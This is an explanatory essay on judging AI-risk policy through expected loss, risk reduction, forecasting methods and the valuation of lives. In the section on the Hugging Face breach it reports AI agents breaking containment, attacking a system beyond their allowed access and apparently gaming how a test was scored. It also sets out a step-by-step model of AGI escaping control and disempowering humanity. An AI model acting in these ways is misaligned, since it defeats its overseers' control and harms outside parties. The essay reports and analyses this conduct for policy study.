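# Judging whether a small chance of a large harm justifies a specific AI policy

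## What the argument claims and what a decision needs

People who argue for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) often multiply the probability of a harm by its size. Advanced AI might cause a catastrophe that kills a very large number of people. Nobody knows how likely that is, but the harm would be so great that even a small probability gives a large product, and many researchers and politicians conclude that governments should act. US agencies reason similarly when they put a money value on small risks of death to write health, safety and environmental rules, and legal scholars have extended this kind of analysis to pandemics and climate change. It is harder to say whether the argument justifies any particular policy, such as a licensing scheme for AI developers or a ban on certain systems.

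Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, argued in an interview with Gilson (2026) that even a 1% probability of disaster, rather than 90%, would justify economically large measures. *the basic argument for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from a 1% chance of developing within a decade a technology that humanity might not survive, and calls for urgent investigation and precautionary investment. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. By then, growing numbers of US lawmakers were calling for new rules, as The Indian Express reported in *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*.

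The usual argument is that a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L, and that because the product p × L is very large, the policy should be adopted.

### The missing step

The policy appears only in the argument's conclusion, and none of the premises concern its effect on p. But a large risk supports a policy only if the policy reduces that risk by enough. A rule that left p unchanged would provide no protection, however large p × L is.

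In September 2026, members of the US Congress were backing several AI proposals. According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, Representative Ro Khanna called for a new federal agency and backed "kill switches" that could shut down dangerous systems. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest humans, and Senator Amy Klobuchar was working on a bill that would make developers test their models with government experts. These proposals all respond to the same fear, so p × L is the same for each and gives no reason to prefer one. They differ in how much they would reduce the risk and in what society would give up to adopt them.

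A person can also accept the premises and doubt the remedies. In *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, the economist Kaushik Basu takes the danger seriously and calls the proposals for a pause or a ban sensible, but he warns that they may not work. Companies and countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by pressing on while its rivals hold back. Basu still wants the United States to seek an agreement with China. A higher estimate of p would not resolve his doubt about whether the curbs would work.

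Jones has worked out how much hangs on this step. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) he models a society that can give up part of its income to lower a one-time risk of extinction. His main settings put the risk at 1% and assume that spending can remove at most half of it. He then needs three quantities:

- ξ, the share of the removable risk that one full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate, which he sets at 0.5;
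- T, the number of years of spending, which he sets at 10;
- W, the value of the lives exposed to the removable risk, which comes to about 0.6 of a year's GDP.

To a close approximation, it is best to spend nothing whenever ξ × T × W is less than 1. The main settings give 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year. If the spending is only a fifth as effective, with the risk still at 1% and the value of the lives unchanged, the product falls to 0.6 and the best amount is zero. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn settings. Most runs favoured large spending, but about a third gave zero because the risk was very small or very hard to reduce. Jones assumes the effectiveness figures rather than measuring them in an actual safety programme, and he leaves open which policies the money should pay for.

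A better version of the argument starts from the change in the risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is correct if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, since 0.001 times a world population of more than eight billion is more than eight million. If it meant 0.1% of an existing 10% risk, the expected number would be about 800,000. A stated risk reduction is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether it is in percentage points or relative to the existing risk. Gowers's estimate is also conditional, so the case for the research depends on whether mathematicians can achieve that reduction.

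*CENTRY* (2026), a proposed model for tracking and regulating AI risk over time, contains a theorem under which regulation lowers total risk on average. The theorem assumes that a regulatory action works with at least some minimum probability, and that this probability is high enough to outweigh the growth in risk when the action fails. Neither the theorem nor an accurate prediction of the risk establishes these assumptions. They require separate causal evidence that the regulation works.

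### The test for a policy

Expected loss is the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its loss. For a single catastrophe that either happens or does not, this is p × L, the catastrophe's probability times its loss. For example, the annual chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300, according to the Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh's lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). If a fire would do $300,000 of damage, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. New wiring that halved the chance of a fire would be worth $500 a year to the owner, not $1,000, because half of the risk would remain.

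For both the wiring and an AI policy, the quantity that matters is the risk reduction, usually written Δp. This is how much the policy lowers the probability of the harm compared with a stated alternative. The alternative must be stated because some safeguards usually exist even without a new law. In the United States, a voluntary White House scheme lets federal reviewers see new AI models up to 30 days before release, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline, as Axios reported in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). The Δp of a mandatory testing law therefore includes only the risk reduction it adds to measures like these.

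A policy improves on the stated alternative if

Δp × L + B > C + H

Here B stands for side benefits, the gains that arise whether or not the catastrophe would have happened. For example, a rule that makes developers secure their systems may also prevent ordinary data theft. C is the cost, which includes the money that firms and regulators spend and the benefits of AI that the policy delays. H stands for the harms that the policy itself adds, each weighted by its probability. If a policy would make the catastrophe smaller as well as less likely, the first term becomes the total reduction in expected loss.

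Leaving out H is a mistake even when the purpose of a policy is safety, because policy choices often have catastrophic risks on both sides. Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2022) makes this point in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, an essay on how US agencies should treat extreme risks. Research on new pathogens might provide the means to stop the next pandemic or might cause one, and AI might find cures for the worst diseases or might destroy humanity. A rule that slows dangerous research may also slow protective research, and an analyst who counts only the first effect will overstate the rule's value.

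A policy must pass this test and also beat the other options. The analyst calculates Δp × L + B − C − H for each option against the same baseline and looks for the largest result. An expensive rule can be better than no rule and still be a poor choice if a cheaper one would achieve most of the same risk reduction. This is the benefit-cost analysis that US agencies already use for major regulations, with the probability of a catastrophe included explicitly.

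### Known probabilities and deep uncertainty

The arithmetic is the same for a house fire and an AI catastrophe, but the evidence behind the numbers is very different. Insurers have long records of fires, while no such record exists for catastrophes from advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has put the danger at 10% to 20%, but he also says that anyone who gives such a figure is making a wild guess, as Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

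Economists have argued for a century about what follows from this. Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put numbers on the chances, from uncertainty, where they cannot. In 1937, John Maynard Keynes thought there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities on questions such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. John Kay and Mervyn King extend the point to pandemics, nuclear annihilation and the subjection of humans to robots, and hold that people can discuss these only through stories.

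Phillips-Robins rejects the distinction for practical purposes. He draws on Milton Friedman, who observed that people act as if they had assigned probabilities even when they decline to state any. Someone who takes the subway every day treats the chance of an attack on any given morning as negligible. A pedestrian at a crossing must either walk or wait, and a policymaker who does nothing about a danger has also made a choice that has consequences. On this view, policymakers should improve poor estimates rather than fall back on intuition, which suffers from the same biases.

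That reply shows convincingly that people who refuse to give a number still have to decide, but it proves less than Phillips-Robins wants. A government that declines to regulate reveals only that it considers the risk too low to justify regulation, not whether it puts the probability at 1% or 0.001%. The reply also does not help when some members of a legislature think catastrophe almost impossible and others expect it, because the legislature as a whole then has no single probability for an observer to infer.

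For these reasons, the term "deep uncertainty" is useful in a broader sense than the one Phillips-Robins attacks, to describe situations where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. Each party may have its own estimate, but not one that the others have good reason to accept.

Deep uncertainty in this sense does not favour either side, because a policy's drawbacks can be as hard to estimate as the danger. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Matthew Tokson (2024) replies to critics who say governments should set aside AI risks that nobody can quantify. He points out that governments already regulate in areas such as climate change and pandemics based on estimates, and he favours precaution. But he grants that regulation could be unjustified if the benefits it impedes, which are also uncertain, probably outweigh the harms.

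### Leigh's lecture on the economics of extinction

Leigh's lecture at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026 makes a careful case for taking small probabilities of enormous harm seriously. He accepts that catastrophic risks involve uncertainty in Knight's sense, which makes expected values harder to apply. He keeps cost-benefit analysis anyway because, he argues, abandoning it would mean losing a disciplined way to account for the scale of the loss.

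Leigh's case rests mainly on irreversibility. Output recovers after a recession or a war, and a government can repeal a bad policy, but extinction is permanent and society loses everything that would have followed. Leigh infers that uncertainty is a reason to put more weight on prevention, because nobody could learn from the failure and try again. He adds that the true risk may be higher than the estimate. This point is weaker, since a thin record can also produce estimates that are too high. The point about irreversibility holds whether the estimates are too low or too high. It affects how heavily to count the loss, but it does not show that any given measure would prevent it.

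Leigh models the probability of extinction as rising with the stock of dangerous capability and falling with the stock of defensive capacity. Mitigation can therefore work by restraining dangerous capability or building up defensive capacity, and the risk reduction is the sum of the two effects. For AI, defensive capacity includes safety research, testing before release and institutions willing to slow deployment when warning signs appear. Leigh judges that none of these is likely to suffice alone and that together they reduce the danger, but he doesn't estimate by how much. He comes closest to a specific policy when he suggests that slowing or scrutinising the use of AI to build better AI "could" have high value, even if it modestly delayed progress.

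He does not claim more than this supports. He says he is not advocating a single policy, and he ends with five priorities: asking how each policy affects the risk of extinction, taking prevention more seriously, governing new technologies with foresight, cooperating internationally, and bringing survival into economics. Anyone citing the lecture to support compulsory licences, for example, would still have to supply Δp, C and H for the licences.

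### An invented example

This worked example uses invented numbers to illustrate the steps. The numbers are not estimates of the danger from AI or the effect of any real law.

In the invented example, a government is considering new rules for the developers of the most capable AI systems. The danger is a catastrophe that would kill one million people within the next ten years, which is far short of extinction. The government values each death at $10 million, in line with the value of a statistical life that US agencies commonly use. That value is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. The loss L is therefore 1,000,000 × $10 million, or $10 trillion.

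The government's advisers disagree about how the catastrophe might come about, and they have three models. A model here is an account of how the risk arises and how a policy affects it, not an AI system. The three together form the model set. With no new rule, they give these results:

| Invented model | Probability over ten years | Expected loss with no new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.01% | $1 billion |
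| Middle | 1% | $100 billion |
| High-risk | 10% | $1,000 billion |

Each figure in the last column is the probability times $10 trillion; for the low-risk model, 0.0001 × $10 trillion = $1 billion.

The government has three options. It can leave existing law as it stands. It can adopt a reporting package, which would cut the probability of the catastrophe by a tenth at a net cost of $1 billion ($3 billion in costs minus $2 billion in side benefits). Or it can require licences, which would cut the probability in half at a cost of $60 billion. Each cut is a fraction of whatever probability a model gives. The example assumes at first that these fractions are the same under all three models and that the costs already include any harms the policies add.

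The advisers agree about the size of the harm but not its probability, and that disagreement accounts for the entire range in the expected loss, from $1 billion to $1,000 billion.

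## Estimating the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe

In the invented example, three advisers put the probability of the same catastrophe at 0.01%, 1% and 10%. Published estimates for AI differ at least as widely, so anyone who uses one needs to know what it is based on. A forecaster can count how often similar events have happened, model how the event would come about, or rely on personal judgement. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, review these methods and conclude that none of them gives a probability of human extinction from AI that governments should act on. Much of their argument also applies to smaller catastrophes, but less strongly, because more events of that size have happened.

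### Past frequencies

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice matters little. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different dataset might change the estimate by only 20%. For extinction from AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that these cases provide no evidence about whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

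Even a long record is a poor guide to events far outside it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which attacks become rarer at a steady rate as death tolls rise. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises readers not to take the figure very seriously, because the pattern holds across three orders of magnitude and the calculation extends it across another seven. If the trend line curved slightly downwards, the probability could be a thousand times lower.

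Past frequencies are more useful for harms of a size that has occurred before. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, counted four natural pandemics on the scale of a million deaths in the past hundred years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in a decade is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%. No AI system has caused a disaster of that size, but capable systems have existed for so short a time that this is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the annual chance were 10%, there would be a 59% chance of no disaster in five years.

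### Causal models

A forecaster who understands what causes an event can estimate its probability without having seen one. Asteroid impacts are the best example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often a large one should occur. Researchers can then use physics, supplemented by data from nuclear tests, to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin world agriculture.

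For AI, the best-known attempt is a six-step chain that Joseph Carlsmith published in 2021. Using his own numbers, he estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to about 10%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay on the statistics of such models, adapts the chain to the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI) escaping human control. It surveys 42 people from the AI risk community, who estimated the probability of each step, assuming that someone builds AGI and that the earlier steps have happened.

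| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Systems that share human aims are much harder to build than attractive ones that do not | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI meets conditions that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
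| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six steps (the product) | 18.7% |

A chain like this divides one very hard question into smaller ones and shows where people disagree. The 14 respondents who described themselves as experts gave the fifth step 75.9%, compared with 57.0% for the whole group, and that difference accounts for almost all of the gap between the two groups' totals. The chain also shows which step a policy would have to affect.

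But the inputs are still personal judgements, and multiplying them can give the wrong answer. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each remaining stage. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to overlook the correlation between stages, since a candidate strong enough to survive one is more likely to survive the next. The stages of an AI catastrophe could be correlated too, because whatever makes a system hard to align might also make it hard to contain. A single chain also leaves out other routes to disaster, which here include deliberate misuse.

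### Personal judgement

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best exercise of its kind. Some of the 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and others were "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-range predictions. For months they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

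The AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave figures too small to distinguish from zero on the published graph. Few participants changed their minds. The institute then brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI, as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes. Many of their disagreements stemmed from differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

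Narayanan and Kapoor also read the tournament forecasters' reasons. Some forecasters imagined AI systems manipulating the people who run critical infrastructure, while others thought AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they deny that it gives the forecasters' hunches more authority than anyone else's.

The wording of a question can affect estimates more than who answers it. When the institute asked 912 college graduates to give the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 2%. It later gave members of the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of people's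 answers to shift toward the first numbers they see. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

### What track records can show

People can trust a forecaster whose reasoning they do not understand if the forecaster has a good record. The usual standard is calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a calibration record cannot show whether a forecaster overstates the probability of very rare events.

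They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who judge different sets of events. In both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G's forecast for a one-in-a-million event is 10,000 times too high. But only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and even on those events G scores only slightly worse than F would.

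The logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. F's average lead on this score is on the order of 0.01², or one in ten thousand, which is far smaller than the differences caused by chance in which events happen. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each person would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. With the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, the lead is on the order of 0.01³ and the number of forecasts needed rises to about a trillion.

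These figures apply to total scores. A more direct check, which looks only at the events to which G gave a 1% chance, needs far less data. If there are 300 such events, all independent, and none happens, G's forecasts are probably too high, because events with a true probability of 1% would all fail to happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So evaluators can detect exaggerated forecasts of rare events when they have many such forecasts to check. But nobody can collect 300 independent events that resemble an AI catastrophe, and skill at forecasting rare storms or bankruptcies might not carry over. The lack of a reference class is therefore a stronger objection than the amount of data that total scores require.

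Narayanan and Kapoor add reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose a higher number. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, on the ground that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That burden concerns how governments should justify restrictions, so it isn't evidence that the danger is smaller.

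By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers, and the institute compared the forecasts with the outcomes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The participants had underestimated AI progress. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and domain experts had given 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

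Over all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups were more accurate than the educated public but no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. People's accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who insisted on using the tournament's estimates to prefer the superforecasters', and these results remove much of the reason for doing so. The results also do not show that the experts' higher estimates are right, because both groups' errors on AI were about what systems would be able to do rather than how much harm they would cause.

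### Why decision-makers still need estimates

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who avoid numbers still make predictions, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write, without giving a figure, that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

Numbers also let people follow how opinion responds to news. In December 2021, the forecasting website Metaculus asked its users whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. This is good evidence that forecasts of a single event can be useful. But people forecasting an AI catastrophe don't have many earlier cases to learn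 from, as these forecasters did with wars and troop movements, and they won't soon find out whether they were right.

Phillips-Robins's argument that policymakers make a choice even when they do nothing applies here too. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, makes a similar point about the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to support their warning, yet NASA still had to decide whether to launch. When doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with rough expert judgements.

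Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they oppose a government restricting people's freedom based on numbers it cannot explain to them. Phillips-Robins would have agencies add a plausible case in words whenever an analysis relies heavily on a low probability of an enormous loss. On either view, an official who says only that "experts put the risk at 5%" has not justified a policy. An analyst can still use a rough estimate as an openly stated assumption, and can vary it to see whether the conclusion changes or calculate the break-even probability, at which two policies have equal expected loss.

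### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasters answered separately for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

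| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

On these figures, a forecaster's view of AI progress changes the estimate for 2100 by a factor of five. The errors in the 2022 tournament matter because people who thought rapid progress unlikely would have given too little weight to the scenario that experts consider more dangerous.

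The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%.

Another survey's figures look far more alarming. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments added no further safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, they judged that five still had more than a 10% chance.

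The two surveys define catastrophe differently, so their results do not contradict each other. In the MIT study, an event qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or a collapse of privacy or democratic norms, so an economic disaster that killed nobody could count. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is roughly 800 million deaths. The invented example, a million deaths in ten years, lies between the two, and neither survey gives a probability for it.

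### The Hugging Face breach as evidence

Both surveys ended before July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the breach alongside the MIT results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack during a test of their hacking ability. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

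The breach is strong evidence that some steps toward a catastrophe can happen. It showed that containment can fail in practice, and that large numbers of AI agents can work together to attack an outside system their developer had not meant them to access. Anyone who thought this very unlikely has reason to raise their estimate. The breach is much weaker evidence about the later steps. The agents did not kill anyone or gain lasting power over people, and the breach does not show whether a similar failure could grow into a disaster that kills a million people.

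How far a single event should move an estimate depends on how likely the event was under each rival model. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a computer system, and such a breach was three times as likely under a high-risk model as under a low-risk one. The breach then triples the odds of the high-risk model relative to the low-risk one. If it was equally likely under both models, the odds do not change. A sceptic who always expected such breaches, but never expected them to kill many people, can therefore reasonably keep a low estimate.

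### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very low estimates have a weakness of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, A the event that the argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it is not. The full probability is

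P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw alone then adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, so the reader should put the total risk about a thousand times higher than the report does.

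Ord and colleagues think that one in a thousand probably understates the chance of a flaw. They cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They developed the point in response to fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

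The correction makes much less difference to estimates that are already moderate. In the invented example, suppose each adviser's model has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the risk would then be 1%. The low-risk adviser's figure rises from 0.01% to 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.109%, about eleven times higher. The high-risk adviser's falls from 10% to 9.1%. Model error therefore doesn't always make a risk look worse; it pulls extreme estimates towards whatever one would believe without the model. (The rest of the example keeps the three original figures.)

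To judge how likely an argument is to fail, Ord and colleagues separate its background theory, the model built on that theory, and the calculations. The calculation in Carlsmith's chain is a simple multiplication, so the doubt concerns the theory and the model. A second argument that does not share Carlsmith's assumptions would reduce that doubt, because both arguments would have to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly object that no model can be used to estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, so a corrected figure is still partly a guess. But leaving out the correction amounts to guessing that this probability is zero.

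### Combining several estimates

A government with three estimates may want to combine them into a single number. The arithmetic mean of 0.01%, 1% and 10% is about 3.7%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is about 0.46%. With a loss of $10 trillion, the expected loss is $367 billion using the arithmetic mean and $46 billion using the geometric mean. Licences that halved the risk would prevent roughly $180 billion of expected loss in the first case and $23 billion in the second. They would cost $60 billion, so the choice of average would determine whether they were worth having.

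The arithmetic mean is right when the estimates come from rival models of the world, exactly one of which is correct, and the government considers each equally likely. The probability of catastrophe is then the sum of one third of each model's estimate, by the same rule as in Ord and colleagues' formula. If the models are not equally likely, the weights should differ. Weights of 60%, 30% and 10% on the low-risk, middle and high-risk models give 1.3%. The highest estimate contributes most of the total in both cases, so the weight on the high-risk model needs careful justification.

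The geometric mean makes sense when several people estimate the same quantity from similar evidence, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Such errors tend to cancel when the estimates are multiplied. Samotsvety combines its members' forecasts this way. But the method is very sensitive to low estimates. If the low-risk adviser said 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean would fall from 0.46% to 0.1%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero.

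*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* shows how much an estimate can depend on the method of averaging. Multiplying the average answers to the six steps gave 18.7%. In each of 5,000 simulations, one respondent's answer was then drawn at random for every step, and the six answers were multiplied. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, but around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more, and the arithmetic mean was far above 1.6%. The essay concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world. Even if that is right, a government that cannot tell whether its world is low-risk has to count the dangerous possibilities in proportion to their probability, as the arithmetic mean does. The 1.6% describes a typical simulation and would understate the expected loss.

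Forecasts from people who share a model can therefore reasonably be combined with a geometric mean or a median, and forecasts from different models with a weighted arithmetic mean. The 2022 tournament supports the first method, since the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's on the 38 questions. Averaging cannot show whether the advisers' weights are right, and some decision rules avoid this problem by not using probabilities.

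### Reporting a range

An estimate is useful to others only if they can see what it refers to and how the forecaster reached it. The forecaster should define the harm and the period, and state which safeguards they assumed. The assumption about safeguards is easy to overlook with AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of business, and it is hard to say what would happen without any safety work.

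Samotsvety's pandemic forecast is a good example to follow. It lists six individual estimates, from 10% to 30%, and gives their geometric mean, 22%, next to the historical rate of 33.5%. A reader can see that the forecasters expect fewer pandemics than the record implies, and ask why. Many published forecasts give less detail. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* criticises several that give probabilities and a few points of disagreement but no complete argument or model. Readers also need the exact wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the expert panel, after an error over how it had framed a survey question.

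For the invented example, a usable statement might read, "Under existing law, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe with a million deaths in the next ten years is between 0.01% and 10%. The range comes from three models, each based on a different account of how the catastrophe would arise. If all three are equally likely to be correct, the probability is 3.7%. No past frequency supports any of these figures. More than half of the difference between the models' estimates would disappear if we knew whether developers could contain a system that escaped their control."

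## Valuing the harm and handling extreme stakes

To calculate expected loss from a range of probabilities, the analyst also needs a figure for L. Estimates of L vary fairly little for a catastrophe that kills a million people. If the catastrophe might kill everyone, they differ by far more than the thousandfold gap between the three advisers' probabilities, mostly because people disagree about what to count.

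### From small risks to a price for each death

The invented example uses a value of a statistical life of $10 million. Economists derive such values from how people treat small risks. Leigh explains in his lecture that if people will pay a certain amount to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 1,000, the value of a statistical life is roughly 1,000 times that amount. So if 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 for a safety measure that cuts their risk by that much, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, though none of them has put a price on a certain death, their own or anyone else's.

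The example sets L at $10 trillion by counting a million deaths in one event as a million times as bad as a single death and by leaving out damage to the economy and public institutions. An analyst could reasonably change either choice, but should say so.

The method becomes unreliable when everyone may die. Few people who would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk of death could pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Valuing each of the world's 8.2 billion lives at $10 million gives a loss of $82,000 trillion, or about 700 years of world output. No society could pay that much, so the figure does not measure what anyone would give up to prevent extinction.

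The American figure also reflects American incomes. If everyone in the world valued a 1 in 1,000 cut in the risk of death at $10,000, the average person would be willing to give up most of a year's income, since world output is only about $13,000 per person. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, uses a rough value of 100 times a person's yearly consumption per death and warns that even ordinary estimates vary widely. Using output per person in place of consumption, that comes to $1.3 million per death and about $10,800 trillion for the whole population. The legal scholar Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" for extinction, which Phillips-Robins cites, is $600 trillion. The highest of the three totals, which applies the American figure to everyone, is more than 130 times the lowest, and none of them depends on counting future generations.

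But a policy rarely saves people from certain death. If it lowers the probability of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, each person's chance of dying falls by 1 in 1,000, and the value of a statistical life applies to changes of this kind. If a statistical life is valued at 100 times yearly income, the change is worth about a tenth of a year's income to each person. Jones's spending model uses the method this way. The result covers only what people would pay for their own safety, and leaves out how much they care that their children and friends would die too, or that nobody would come after them.

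### Future people and the discount rate

Whether to count the people who would have been born after an extinction is a moral question. Leigh sets out two answers from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so extinction harms the people alive at the time but not people who are never born. On the total view, extinction also destroys the value of every worthwhile life that would have followed. About 100 billion people have lived so far, and one estimate Leigh cites allows for a billion billion future people for each of them. Moving from the first view to the second could multiply L by about 10¹⁹.

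Discounting reduces the figure again. Economists commonly value a benefit 3% to 5% less for each year it is delayed. At a yearly discount rate r, a benefit that arrives every year forever is worth 1/r times one year's benefit. The table applies this formula to a human population of constant size. The calculation in the last row requires an end date, so it uses the further 1.6 million years that *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) assumes humanity will last, by analogy with *Homo erectus*.

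| Discount rate | Value of the whole future, in years of present-day life |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0% | 1,600,000 |

Using a discount rate of 5% instead of zero therefore reduces the estimated loss from extinction by a factor of 80,000. Leigh thinks the usual rates are unsuitable for human lives, because at 5% one life today is worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now. This is a good reason to reject 5% for lives, but it does not show which rate to use instead.

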